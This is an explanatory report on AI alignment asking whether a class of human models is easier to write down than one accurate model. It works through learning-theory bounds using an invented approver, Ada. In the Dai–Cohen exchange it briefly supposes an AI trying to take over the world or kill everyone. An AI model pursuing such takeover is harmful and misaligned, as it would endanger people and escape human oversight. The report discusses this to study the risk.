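# Specifying a class of human models versus finding one accurate model of a human

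## What are a model of a human and a class of models?

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue what people want, and much of their work starts from the premise that nobody can write this out in full. In one family of proposals, which this report calls human-prediction approaches, the system predicts what some person would do, approve of, or conclude after long thought, and the prediction determines what the system does or aims at. In the most ambitious version, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity, the AI's goal is whatever a specified process, such as a person's long deliberation, would conclude. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked out a detailed version in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He believed it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not consider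 it an adequate solution.

These proposals seem to need an accurate model of a human, and no one can write one. A common reply is that it may be enough to write down a large collection of candidate models that includes a good one, and let observations of real people favour it.

A human model here is a procedure that takes a situation and returns a probability for each thing a given person might do or say in it. A model of a café's regular customer, given a weekday morning, might return 0.7 for coffee, 0.2 for tea and 0.1 for everything else. The procedure doesn't have to resemble a brain or follow the steps the customer goes through. How accurate the probabilities must be, and in which situations, depends on what the system uses them for.

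### What a system has to predict

The most direct use of a model of a human is imitation, in which the system predicts what the person would do next and does that. The system has to predict what the person would do in every situation it may meet, including ones the person has never been in. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) includes this among its eight research topics, and considers the imitation of people doing complex and difficult tasks.

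An approval-prediction system forecasts a person's judgement of an action. *Approval directed agents*, Christiano's article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes an overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each action available to it, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering the action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely gives an actual rating, so he can oversee many Arthurs. If Arthur plays chess, it plays the moves it expects Hugh to rate highest, even if they are bad. Its model of Hugh must accurately predict his opinion of moves he would never have thought of himself.

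A best guess at Hugh's opinion is also not enough, because Arthur's decision can depend on the probabilities of Hugh's possible opinions, and sometimes most of all on the small ones. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives a terrible rating to crossing a bridge that fails, and deducts only a little for excess caution, the same 1 per cent chance can reverse the decision.

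Predicted deliberation is much more hypothetical. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The system must predict where that reflection would end, but nobody will ever carry it out, so the system can learn only from records of people thinking for ordinary lengths of time. Christiano worries that very long thought might change what he cares about. For approval, he prefers a prediction of what someone would say after a few hours at a desk, which is easier to make and closer to real life.

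Reward inference works out a person's preferences from their behaviour, and its standard form is inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano describes the programme in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* as observing what the user says and does, inferring what the user prefers, and then trying to make the world better by that standard. Predicting behaviour is only a means here, because the system has to get the preferences right. No one observes preferences directly, and Steinhardt and Evans point out that machine learning is much better at accuracy on observed signals than at recovering the unobserved variables behind them. Jessica Taylor illustrates the difficulty with apples in a comment under Stuart_Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). People may like apples, or they may dislike them and irrationally act as if they liked them. The behaviour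 is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an error model, which is an assumption about how people's actions depart from what would best serve their preferences.

Mistakes are easier to catch in some of these uses than in others. A programmer can check an imitator by watching the person it imitates, and can check a forecast of approval by asking Hugh now and then. Nobody can check a forecast of what someone would conclude after a thousand years of reflection that way, and a wrong inference about apples may never produce a wrong forecast.

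### Ada and her requests

An invented example is enough to define the remaining terms. Ada approves or rejects requests at work. Ten yes/no features describe each request, including whether it is cheap, whether it is urgent, and whether someone could undo it afterwards, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible requests. Suppose Ada approves a request exactly when someone could undo it and it is cheap, urgent, or both. She approves 384 of the 1,024. Suppose also that nobody knows this rule, perhaps not even Ada, and that a system has to predict her decisions.

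A programmer might guess a rule, such as "approve whatever is cheap and reversible". This rule is a complete human model in which every probability is 0 or 1. It could have been exactly right, but it is wrong about the 128 requests that are urgent, reversible and not cheap. Watching Ada's answers will not correct it, because the programmer has supplied no other rule to choose.

The programmer might instead write down a model class, the set of candidate models that a learner may consider, fixed before it sees any data. For Ada, a natural class is every rule that depends on at most three of the ten features. There are 120 ways to choose three features from ten. Three yes/no features have eight combinations, and a rule can give either answer, approve or reject, for each combination, so each choice of features allows 2^8 = 256 rules. This gives 120 × 256 = 30,720 rules, but rules that use fewer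 than three features are counted more than once, and only 26,632 are distinct. A more cautious programmer, who doesn't want to assume anything about how many features Ada uses, could take the class of all possible rules, which includes every way of approving or rejecting the 1,024 possible requests.

| Description of Ada | Candidate rules | Bits to name one | What remains to be learned |
|---|---|---|---|
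| One fixed rule | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Rules on at most three features | At most 30,720 | About 15 | Which features she heeds, and her answer to each combination of them |
| All possible rules | 2^1,024 | 1,024 | Her answer to every single request |

The column of bits gives a description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down in a fixed language. Here the language is a numbered list of the models in the class, and fifteen binary digits are enough to number 30,720 rules. Someone without the list also needs a description of the class, but only once, and in Ada's case one English sentence is enough.

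Description length bears directly on learning. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* states the principle in a simple two-part form, in which the best hypothesis minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the data when encoded with its help. Take 100 of Ada's answers. Listing them plainly takes 100 bits. Naming the right three-feature rule takes about 15 bits, and the answers then need no more bits because the rule determines them. Naming a rule from the class of all rules takes 1,024 bits, about ten times as many as the plain list. A learner that compared these totals would have good reason to take the three-feature rule seriously, and no reason yet to use a longer description.

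If Ada has off days, a rule that assigns only probabilities of 0 and 1 can't account for them, so the programmer would use models that give a probability of, say, 0.95 to the answer the rule predicts. Encoding an outcome to which a model gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so each expected answer takes about 0.07 bits and each unexpected one about 4.3.

### Weights on the candidates

A class of models predicts nothing on its own. For any request, exactly half of the 26,632 three-feature rules approve it and half reject it, because every rule's opposite is also in the class. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes the general point that a single probability distribution determines a code, but a family of distributions cannot encode anything until one builds a single distribution from it.

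A common way to build one is to put weights on the candidates. The weights assigned before seeing any data are called the prior. Ada's programmer could give each three-feature rule the same weight, 1/26,632, or could favour simpler rules, for instance by giving a rule that takes *L* bits to write a weight in proportion to 2^−*L*. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) uses a prior that favours simpler candidates. Its candidate policies are small programs assembled from feature detectors, and a grammar assigns each detector a probability. A policy's weight is proportional to the product of those probabilities, so policies with fewer and simpler parts start with more weight.

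The posterior is the set of weights on the rules after they are updated on the data. When Ada rejects her first request, the weight of every rule that would have approved it falls to zero. If all the rules started with equal weights, the 13,316 that remain each have a weight of 1/13,316. If the candidate rules allow for occasional lapses, those that fit badly lose weight but stay above zero. The learner may then act on the rule with the most weight or use the whole posterior. In the experiments with program policies, using the whole posterior modestly improved performance.

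These calculations assume that at least one model in the class is accurate enough to deserve weight. A learning problem is realizable if the class contains the true process, or a model close enough to it for the purpose. Otherwise the class is misspecified. The three-feature class is realizable for Ada as described. If she also cared about a fourth feature, that class would be misspecified, but the class of all rules would still be realizable. If she cared about something that none of the ten features records, such as who sent the request, even the class of all rules could be misspecified. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers that track their own uncertainty. Such a classifier can detect that its data leave a question open only if it has a variable for that question, and they write that choosing the right variables is "quite difficult in practice".

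### Writing a model, writing a class, finding the model

People who argue over whether an AI could rely on a human model often have different tasks in mind. One task is to write down a single accurate model, which for Ada requires knowing her rule. Another is to specify a class of models that contains an accurate one. For that, the programmer needs to know only that Ada uses at most three of the ten features, not which three or how she uses them. A person or program must then find the accurate model within the class, which takes observations of Ada and enough computation to compare the candidates.

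The complaint that nobody can write down a human being is about writing a single model. It may well be true, but it leaves open whether anyone can write a class of models. Likewise, proving that a class contains a good model doesn't identify that model. For example, the class of all rules takes one line to write and, if the ten features are the right ones, is certain to contain Ada's rule. But in this class, her answer to one request gives the learner no information about her answer to any other, so the learner has to collect them all. Even after she has answered 1,023 different requests, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the last request. In the three-feature class, an answer about one request does bear on others, so the learner can hope to stop far sooner, though it needs at least fifteen answers to be sure of identifying whichever rule she follows.

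Published work on imitation learning already divides the labour this way. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), the learner holds a posterior over a class of policies that the demonstrator might be following. The paper assumes that the programmers do not know the true policy, since otherwise they would not need imitation learning. They still have to estimate how much prior weight they gave that policy, because the method has a threshold that should be set a few orders of magnitude below that weight.

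A rough model can help here without being accurate. *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior* (Syed, 2012) starts from a simplified decision problem that captures the mentor's situation imperfectly, and gives more prior weight to policies that would do well in it. The mentor may well act differently from the best policy in the simplified problem, and demonstrations can then shift the weights. In Syed's experiments, this prior sped up learning of the mentor's behaviour. Ada's programmer could likewise use the wrong guess about cheap and reversible requests by giving slightly more prior weight to the rules that resemble it.

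The search also goes faster if the learner can choose its questions. Taylor and colleagues describe active learners, which keep every hypothesis that fits the data well enough and ask a person to label cases on which those hypotheses disagree. They illustrate this with an old parable about an army's neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network had learned to sort the pictures by brightness. A learner with both hypotheses in its class, tank type and brightness, could have asked a person to label one picture of an American tank on a sunny day.

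## Why might a class be easier to write down than one accurate model?

Nobody seems to have published a canonical statement of the argument for writing down a class. Its parts come from online discussions in which Christiano, Jessica Taylor and others disagreed about how an AI could predict people. Put together, they give three premises:

1. A person's behaviour takes very many bits to describe, and nobody knows what most of those bits are, so nobody can write out an accurate human model by hand.
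2. A general class, such as all programs up to some length or all neural networks of a given size, takes few bits to describe, and at least one of its members is an accurate human model.
3. Observations of people can supply the bits that single out an accurate member.

If all three hold, programmers can obtain a human model that none of them could have written.

People can't write down a human model because they don't know what each part should do, not because it would be too long. *Training human models is an unsolved problem* compares writing down human values with writing down how people judge whether a picture contains a cat. Nobody can do either, yet a neural network that recognises cats can fit into a few megabytes. The source code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, is more than a gigabyte, and people could write most of it because they knew what each part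 was for. Programmers don't know this for cat recognition, so they write down a network with adjustable weights and use labelled pictures to set them.

A class can also be much narrower than all networks of a given size. According to the same post, the easiest kind of value learning starts from a ready-made model of a person, with separate parts for beliefs and values, and adjusts its parameters until it fits the training data. But designers want the finished model to have many good properties, and each one makes a satisfactory model harder to find.

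Learned models may also fail less badly than written ones. *But exactly how complex and fragile* includes a guess that this is true of values. Someone who describes a face in words may forget to mention nostrils, but a face that a machine-learning system has learned imperfectly usually still looks very much like a face. Learned values that are somewhat off might likewise be closer to human values than a written list with an item missing. But a system learns faces from pictures of faces, and nobody has comparable examples of values to train it on, so the comparison is more encouraging for predicting what people do than for working out what they want.

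### How many bits?

A class can have a short description even when each of its members needs a long one. For example, one class contains all neural networks with ten layers of 1,000 units, in which each unit has a 16-bit weight for each of the 1,000 numbers that reach it. That sentence comes close to defining the class, but each member has ten million weights, so specifying one takes 160 million bits. Changing 1,000 to 100,000 throughout adds a few characters to the definition and increases the bits needed to specify a member to 1.6 trillion. The networks behind modern language models have more complicated layers, but a programmer can still define a class of them in a few hundred lines of code, or roughly 100,000 bits. A complete count would include the software libraries that the code relies on, which are much longer but contain nothing about any particular person.

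The amount of information needed to describe a person is far less certain. *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* puts the entropy of the human brain, roughly the information needed to record its state, at tens of petabytes, but gives no source or calculation. The other sizes below are calculated from round numbers and are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

| What the bits describe | Rough number of bits | What the figure does not measure |
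|---|---|---|
| The state of a brain, as given in *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* | 10^17 | How much of that state affects what the person does |
| 100 trillion synapses, at 5 bits each | 5 × 10^14 | Whether the strengths of the synapses are enough to reproduce behaviour |
| One copy of the human genome: 3.1 billion letters, at 2 bits each | 6 × 10^9 | Anything the person has learned, or the cell and body that the genome needs |
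| All that one person says in 50 years: 10,000 words a day, at 10 bits each | 2 × 10^9 | What the person would have said in other situations |
| Code that defines a class of neural networks | 10^5 | Which member of the class resembles the person |

A complete recording of a brain, together with rules for running it, would be a human model. The description length of the person's behaviour is therefore at most the combined size of the recording and the rules, and a much shorter model might predict the behaviour just as well. Christiano similarly wrote that how a brain physically represents things makes little difference to predictions of what the person will do.

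The size of the genome doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the number of bits needed to describe a person's behaviour. Identical twins have almost the same genome but answer many questions differently, so the sequence can't be a full description of either twin, and much of it may have no bearing on behaviour. But any two human genomes agree on about 999 letters in every 1,000, which suggests that people have a great deal in common. If the same is true of behaviour, a learner could get most of the bits it needs about Ada by watching other people, and would need to watch Ada only for the rest.

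The figures also point to a tension in the argument. If a person's behaviour takes more bits to describe, it is clearer that nobody can write them all down, but observations also have to supply more of them. This problem affects a plan in *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* to pay a representative sample of people to pursue simple, known goals under close surveillance, so that an AI could learn how people try to achieve their goals. The post warns against assuming that anything learned this way is complete if it came from less data than the brain's entropy, which may be more data than anyone could collect. On the figures in the table, everything a person says in fifty years would supply about one part in fifty million of that amount.

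That standard suits someone who wants to capture everything about how a brain works. A predictor needs only the information that affects behaviour in the situations it will meet, and according to the post, a model that is accurate enough might let the AI improve on it later by experiment. The argument for a class therefore depends on behaviour being too complicated for anyone to write down, yet simple enough to learn from the available observations. The table doesn't show whether behaviour meets both conditions.

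### Fragile minds and wrong models

Christiano argued that the fragility of minds, one objection to modelling people at all, makes a person easier to specify precisely. The objection is that a small change to a simulated brain might make it behave quite differently, much as a computer stops working properly when someone flips a few of its bits at random. Christiano accepted that a slightly wrong simulation would make bad predictions, but argued that these would let observers rule it out quickly. The effect of random bit flips matters to someone predicting a computer only if they expect flips to happen.

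In Ada's case, any two different rules that use at most three features disagree on at least 128 of the 1,024 possible requests. A wrong rule therefore has at most a 7 in 8 chance of matching her answer to a random request, and at most about a 7 per cent chance of matching her answers to twenty in a row. If the class instead contains all possible rules, a wrong rule may be wrong about only one request, which gives it a 98 per cent chance of matching all twenty answers.

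So Christiano's reply works well against models whose mistakes show up often in the situations a learner observes. It protects much less against a model that is right on every ordinary working day and wrong only in emergencies, because such a model can match the person for years.

### A class that contains everything

A class that contains a good human model is very easy to write down. The class of all computer programs up to a hundred petabytes long almost certainly contains one, if the estimate of the brain's entropy is even roughly right. It also contains good models of everyone else, and a huge number of models that match everything Ada has done so far but make nonsensical predictions about what she will do tomorrow.

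The argument has content only with two further premises:

4. The good model starts with enough prior weight for a feasible number of observations to bring it to the top.
5. Someone can carry out the search with the computation available.

If a class has 2^*L* rules and all start with equal weight, each has a weight of 2^−*L*, and naming one takes *L* bits. When an answer from Ada splits the remaining weight evenly, it doubles the weight of every rule that fits the answer. Singling out one rule therefore takes about fifteen such answers in the three-feature class and 1,024 in the class of all rules. Nobody could write down the bits that identify Ada's rule, so a programmer who writes down a class still has to get them from the observations.

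The choice of class and prior therefore matters, even though either one might take a single line to write. The three-feature class includes the information that Ada ignores at least seven of the ten features, which saves the learner from collecting about a thousand answers. A prior that favours short programs includes a similar guess, that people are more regular than a random list of responses. Christiano pointed out in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) that favouring simplicity has its own hazards, but some such preference is unavoidable, because without one the learner has to collect every answer separately.

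The prior doesn't have to be exactly right. If the good model gets a thousandth of the weight it could have had, finding it takes about ten more answers that each rule out half the remaining models. Taylor, discussing how to infer people's values, similarly thought that a prior over behaviour that was only somewhat wrong would probably be fine, because people can test short-term predictions of behaviour against what happens.

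Even with plenty of data, finding an accurate model can take too much computation. Suppose Ada's requests had 1,000 features and her decisions depended on ten of them. Specifying her rule would take about 1,100 bits, and several thousand answers would contain enough information to predict most of her decisions. A busy office might supply those in a year or two. But there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten features from 1,000, and testing them all at a billion choices a second would take a computer around eight million years. Faster methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast for every rule of this kind when the learner sees only random requests.

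The search becomes easy if Ada will answer requests that the learner makes up. The learner takes one request she approves and one she rejects, and changes the first, one feature at a time, until it matches the second. At some point her answer flips, and the feature that has just changed must be one she uses. A system that learns only from old records can't do this.

### Classes that a learner can search

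In practice, people hoping for a general class have looked to neural networks and similar methods. Training starts from one setting of the weights and improves it in small steps, rather than trying every member of the class. This often finds a good network, although no general theorem guarantees that it will.

People disagreed in 2016 about whether such methods could be enough to predict humans. In a discussion of her notes on how to design aligned systems, Taylor set out an argument that she attributed to Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research group. The argument was that people make plans, so a system that predicts people has to predict planning. It could in principle simulate the physics of a person, but that would take far too much computation. A more realistic predictor would work out what the person is trying to achieve, then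 use its own ability to plan to guess the person's next steps. Its designers would therefore need to understand planning, and would face some of the same theoretical problems as anyone trying to define good planning.

Another participant wasn't convinced, writing that most of their own behaviour seemed roughly predictable from a model far simpler than their brain. They argued that an AI shouldn't need hand-made planning faculties to predict planners, just as it doesn't need weather faculties to predict the weather. They didn't claim that neural networks or neural Turing machines (networks with an external memory) would be enough, but they expected growing success from "efficiently learnable" model classes of that kind, which have no built-in planning.

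Taylor answered that a person becomes harder to predict the longer they spend thinking. Someone who solves a complicated mathematical problem breaks it into parts, and a system that predicts the solution may have to do the same. If it picks unhelpful parts, it will predict badly unless it has enormous amounts of hardware. She thought this was clear for two weeks of thinking but less clear for a minute, when recognising patterns might sometimes be enough. She suspected that weather forecasting needs only a primitive kind of planning, such as deciding which clouds to simulate in detail.

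By the end, the two agreed on more than they had expected. Taylor accepted that a network could probably learn to plan without anyone understanding how. She still doubted that people could train a *safe* predictor of planners without understanding planning. She thought a very accurate predictor would be safe, but a fairly accurate one might be good at making plans and bad at telling what the person wanted, and so sometimes produce a competent plan for the wrong goal.

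The remark about learnable classes is thus a reasonable answer to the charge that a class of everything is useless. It replaces a class that certainly contains a good model but that nobody can search with a searchable class that may not contain one. In another exchange, Christiano gave a reason to think the requirement is hard to meet. An AI can tell that people solve Sudoku puzzles even if it can't solve them in a human-like way, because checking a solution is easier than finding one. The same holds for every task whose results are easier to check than to produce. He concluded that an AI would need most human abilities before it could imitate people well enough that it couldn't tell the imitations from real people.

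### What an accurate imitation would cost

Even if a class contains a good model and people can search it, using it might take too many resources to be worthwhile. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, raised this objection in a discussion with Michael Cohen, who later co-wrote *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Dai thought that an imitation accurate enough to be safe would probably take much more computation or research to create than a general AI of human ability. Far fewer of the programs that training might produce would count as a faithful imitation of people than as a general AI. If faithful imitations were a millionth as common, picking one out would take about twenty more bits of information. Dai also expected an imitation to need much more specific and expensive training data, but he was less sure that it would take more computation to run.

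Cohen replied that the two systems have to learn much the same things. A general AI that pursues goals in the world has to model the world, including the people in it. A system that imitates the members of a household has to model those people, and therefore what they believe about the world. The general AI also has to plan, which takes more time.

Dai answered that developers would probably create such systems by applying a crude method, such as evolution or the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights, with a great deal of computation until it produced something smarter. If the goal is a general AI, this stage needs no data about people in particular, because the resulting system can study people efficiently afterwards. An accurate imitation would require the crude method itself to learn about people, which it would do slowly.

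Cohen thought this comparison was uneven. He argued that the crude method could instead produce a smart general-purpose predictor, which he thought was no harder to find than a general AI, and that the predictor could then learn efficiently about people. His reply seems sound, though limited, and later practice partly fits it. Developers have built today's general-purpose systems largely by first training networks to predict human writing, a crude method that has produced very capable predictors. But this training took enormous amounts of human writing, which is closer to what Dai expected, and a good predictor of writing in general may still be a poor model of one particular person.

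Dai also argued that a general AI can save effort by modelling people only as closely as its task requires. An imitator has to reproduce whatever affects their behaviour, including errors that come from quirks of physiology and pictures that happen to bring back a memory. Nobody knows in advance which details it could safely leave out. Cohen answered that the imitator has to be right only in the situations it will face. If its job is to watch a video and report anything suspicious, it needn't know how the same people would run an espionage service. But a general AI has to consider how people would react to plans it never carries out.

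How much this matters depends on the task. Cohen granted that a system trained by trial and reward needs far less data than an imitator to play chess, where modelling people hardly matters, and somewhat less to drive a car. He expected the advantage to shrink for a system that tried to take over the world, because it would have to predict how people reason about strategy and what would make them suspicious. Dai accepted this for the sake of argument but still saw a risk that an AI could kill everyone without a very good model of human strategy. He added that a safe imitation would need an accurate understanding of human values, whereas a rough one could be enough for a dangerous system. Cohen thought moderate errors would be tolerable, because an imitator would have to be extremely inaccurate to model a person as indifferent to human life.

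Neither of them estimated the resources required. Their disagreement matters most for the order of events. If Dai is right, developers could write down a suitable class long before they had the resources to find a safe model in it, and other developers could meanwhile build dangerous systems that require much less information about people.

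## How do observations pick out a good model, and what is guaranteed?

Bayes' rule is the standard way to use observations to favour some models in a class over others. In each new situation, the learner predicts what the person will do by taking a weighted average of the models' probabilities, called a mixture prediction. After the person acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

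The programmer has three models of Ada. The first is the programmer's guess, "cheap and reversible", the second is "cheap", and the third is her actual rule, "reversible, and cheap or urgent". As before, each model gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer its rule predicts. The programmer favors the guess and gives Ada's actual rule only a tenth of the weight.

| What happens | Weight of "cheap and reversible" | Weight of "cheap" | Weight of her actual rule | Mixture's probability for her answer |
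|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| She rejects a cheap, irreversible request | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| She approves an urgent, reversible, expensive one | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| She approves another of the same kind | 0.02 | Under 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The mixture predicted that her second answer would be a rejection, but she approved the request. After that one wrong prediction, her actual rule had the most weight, and the mixture predicted approval the next time such a request came up.

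### How much a poor prior can cost

The usual score for predictions of this kind is log loss, which is −ln *p* if the model gave probability *p* to what happened. This is the code length from Ada's first example, measured in units of about 1.44 bits. Over the three answers, the mixture's total loss is 2.44 and that of Ada's actual rule is 0.15, a gap of 2.29. The gap could never exceed ln 10, or about 2.30, however many requests Ada answered.

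To see why, take any model M with prior weight *w*. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to each answer in turn gives its probability for the whole sequence. The mixture has a probability for the whole sequence too, and this equals the sum of all the models' probabilities, each multiplied by its prior weight. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, shows that updating the weights step by step gives the same result as this single sum. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as M's own term:

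mixture's probability ≥ *w* × M's probability

For any sequence, total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, as Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, explain. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides therefore gives

mixture's total log loss ≤ M's total log loss + ln(1/*w*)

The extra term doesn't grow with the number of answers. The inequality also holds no matter where the answers come from, even if Ada changes her rule every month or tries to confuse the learner. But it guarantees little if every model in the class predicts her badly.

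The gap exactly equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of M's current weight to its prior weight *w*. The weight of her actual rule rose from 0.10 to 0.98, so the gap is ln(0.98/0.10), or about 2.29. Since no weight can exceed 1, the gap can't be more than ln(1/*w*).

### Good approximations are enough

The inequality holds for every model M in the class. If a model that takes *L* bits to write has weight 2^−*L*, the right-hand side, in bits, is the length of the model plus the length of the encoded data, which is the total in Grünwald's two-part principle. The mixture therefore never does worse than the best two-part description.

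Rough models can therefore give useful guarantees long before accurate ones do. Suppose that a rough model of a person takes 10 bits to describe and loses 0.5 bits per answer, while an accurate one takes 1,000 bits and loses 0.1. Guessing "50 per cent" on every yes/no question loses one bit per answer. The rough model guarantees that the learner does better than guessing after 20 answers, while the accurate model guarantees this only after about 1,100. The accurate model's guarantee becomes the stronger of the two after about 2,500 answers. If an accurate model takes a billion bits, it can't guarantee that the learner beats guessing until the learner has seen more than a billion yes/no answers, so any earlier guarantee has to come from shorter, rougher models.

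Hutter also covers the case in which the true process is missing from the class but a close approximation is present. If the approximation's expected total loss exceeds the true process's by at most *c*, the mixture's exceeds the true process's by at most ln(1/*w*) + *c*. But *c* is a total, so it grows as small errors add up. Suppose Ada follows her rule 97 per cent of the time and the model assumes 95. The mismatch adds about 0.005 to the expected loss per answer, so after roughly 2,100 answers it has added as much as the learner could lose by starting with equal weights on 30,720 rules.

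A learner could instead treat Ada's rate of off days as unknown. There are infinitely many possible rates, so no single one has positive weight and ln(1/*w*) is no use. For sufficiently regular models with *k* adjustable numbers, Grünwald and Roos replace it with about (*k*/2) ln *n* plus a constant, where *n* is the number of observations. The formula has this form because, as Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, a learner can typically estimate such a number only to within about 1/√*n* after *n* observations. All the values in that range predict about equally well, so their weight counts together. For one unknown rate and 1,000 answers, (*k*/2) ln *n* is about 3.5. The regular models are mostly textbook families such as the normal and Poisson distributions, so the formula gives no guarantee for the large neural networks that developers actually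 use.

### Predicting without identifying the model

The learner can predict well without finding out which model is right. Suppose Ada's office handles only reversible requests. "Cheap or urgent" and her actual rule then always give the same prediction, so her answers can't shift weight from one to the other. The mixture predicts her well however the weight is split between them, as long as the requests remain reversible.

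If Ada's answers come from some model in the class, Hutter also proves a bound on the errors in the mixture's probabilities. The squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over every possible answer to every request, have an expected total of at most ln(1/*w*), however many requests there are. With equal weights on 30,720 models and two possible answers, the mixture's probability is wrong by more than 0.1 on at most about 517 requests on average, though the theorem doesn't limit when those errors occur.

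A learner that uses only the leading model has a much weaker guarantee than one that uses the mixture. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* compares the two when the class is a discrete list of models. The mixture's total expected squared error is at most ln(1/*w*), but in general the total for the single model chosen by minimum description length can be exponentially larger. With a weight *w* of 1/30,720, the bound is about 10 for the mixture and in the tens of thousands for the single model. This gap is in the worst-case total, and the single model's error at any given moment still shrinks roughly as one over the number of observations.

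The imitation learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* keeps a set of leading models. Its theoretical error is closer to that of picking one model than to that of the mixture, but it queries the demonstrator for an action when the leading models' predictions differ. These queries become rarer as the differences shrink. The paper proves that the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's, provided the true model stays in the leading set.

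### Fourteen mistakes

If Ada has no off days, each answer either fits a rule or eliminates it, and the learner can predict what the majority of the surviving rules predict. Sutherland and Hu (2025) prove in *Online Learning* that such a learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes, where N is the number of rules, provided that one rule is exactly right. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the surviving rules, because the majority was wrong. With 30,720 rules, fourteen mistakes leave at most one. That one must be Ada's rule, which is never eliminated, so the learner cannot make a fifteenth mistake.

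Following any one surviving rule is riskier, because a mistake may eliminate only that rule. The general limit on mistakes is one less than the number of rules, here 30,719. Ada's learner can make at most 1,024, because there are only that many possible requests and it never gets the same one wrong twice.

A standard variant of the method tolerates off days by halving a rule's weight each time it errs, instead of discarding the rule. If the best rule mispredicts Ada *k* times, the variant makes at most about 2.4 × (*k* + 14.9) mistakes, or about 60 when *k* = 10.

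These limits hold however the requests are chosen, even if an opponent chooses them. But they don't limit when the mistakes happen or how much harm each one does. The learner could handle reversible requests for ten years without an error and then wrongly approve the first irreversible one.

If the class of models is infinite, the number of mistakes may have no limit. Suppose Ada approves everything below a certain price, which could be any real number. Sutherland and Hu show that someone trying to make the learner fail can force a mistake every time, without end, by always asking about the middle of the range still in doubt. But if prices come in whole pence up to £1,000, there are about 100,000 possible cut-offs, and majority voting makes at most 16 mistakes.

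### How many random examples?

A different guarantee applies to a learner that studies a batch of Ada's past answers, picks any rule that fits them all, and keeps using it. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) derives this guarantee from the probability that a bad rule fits every answer in the batch.

Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction *e* of requests. Its chance of matching Ada on one random request is then less than 1 − *e*, and its chance of matching her on *m* independent ones is less than (1 − *e*)^*m*, which is at most e^(−*em*), where the base e is the number 2.718…. If the class H contains |H| rules, the chance that at least one bad rule survives is at most |H| times that. Keeping this below a chosen risk *d* takes

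*m* ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/*d*)) / *e*

random examples. For 30,720 rules, at most 5 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, this is (10.33 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 267 examples.

For the class of all possible rules, ln|H| is 1,024 × ln 2, or about 710, and the same formula gives over 14,000 examples. There are only 1,024 distinct requests, so the guarantee is useless. A cleverer method wouldn't help, because Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. In Ada's case, for any learner with fewer than 512 examples, there is some rule and some mix of requests for which the learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of an error of 12.5 per cent or more.

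Their textbook describes the class of all C++ programs of up to a billion bits as a reasonably mild restriction. For the same accuracy and confidence, the formula requires about 14 billion examples for that class. A person who made 1,000 observable decisions a day would take 38,000 years to supply them. The prior can reduce this number too. If the learner divides the permitted risk among the programs in proportion to their prior weights, ln(1/*w*) replaces ln|H| for a program of weight *w*. A program of a million bits, weighted at 2^−1,000,000, then needs about 14 million examples. That is still a lot for one person to supply, but perhaps not for many people who resemble one another.

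The proof assumes that some rule in the class makes no errors. Without this assumption, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David guarantee only that the learner comes close to the best rule in the class. By their general formula, it takes about 11,200 examples to come within five percentage points of the best three-feature rule's error rate with 95 per cent confidence.

The sample bound also applies only when new requests come from the same source as the old ones, in the same proportions. Ada's case is unusually favourable if all 1,024 requests are equally common, because any wrong three-feature rule then disagrees with hers on at least an eighth of them. About 99 random examples are then enough to identify her rule exactly with 95 per cent confidence. But if the office sees only reversible requests, no number of examples is enough to identify her rule.

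### When several models fit equally well

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* illustrates the problem with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in a labelled collection are standing on snow, but some in a second, unlabelled collection are on grass. The rules "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky" fit the labels equally well. A neural network trained on the labels could learn either rule, so it may misclassify the huskies on grass, and adding more pictures of huskies on snow wouldn't help.

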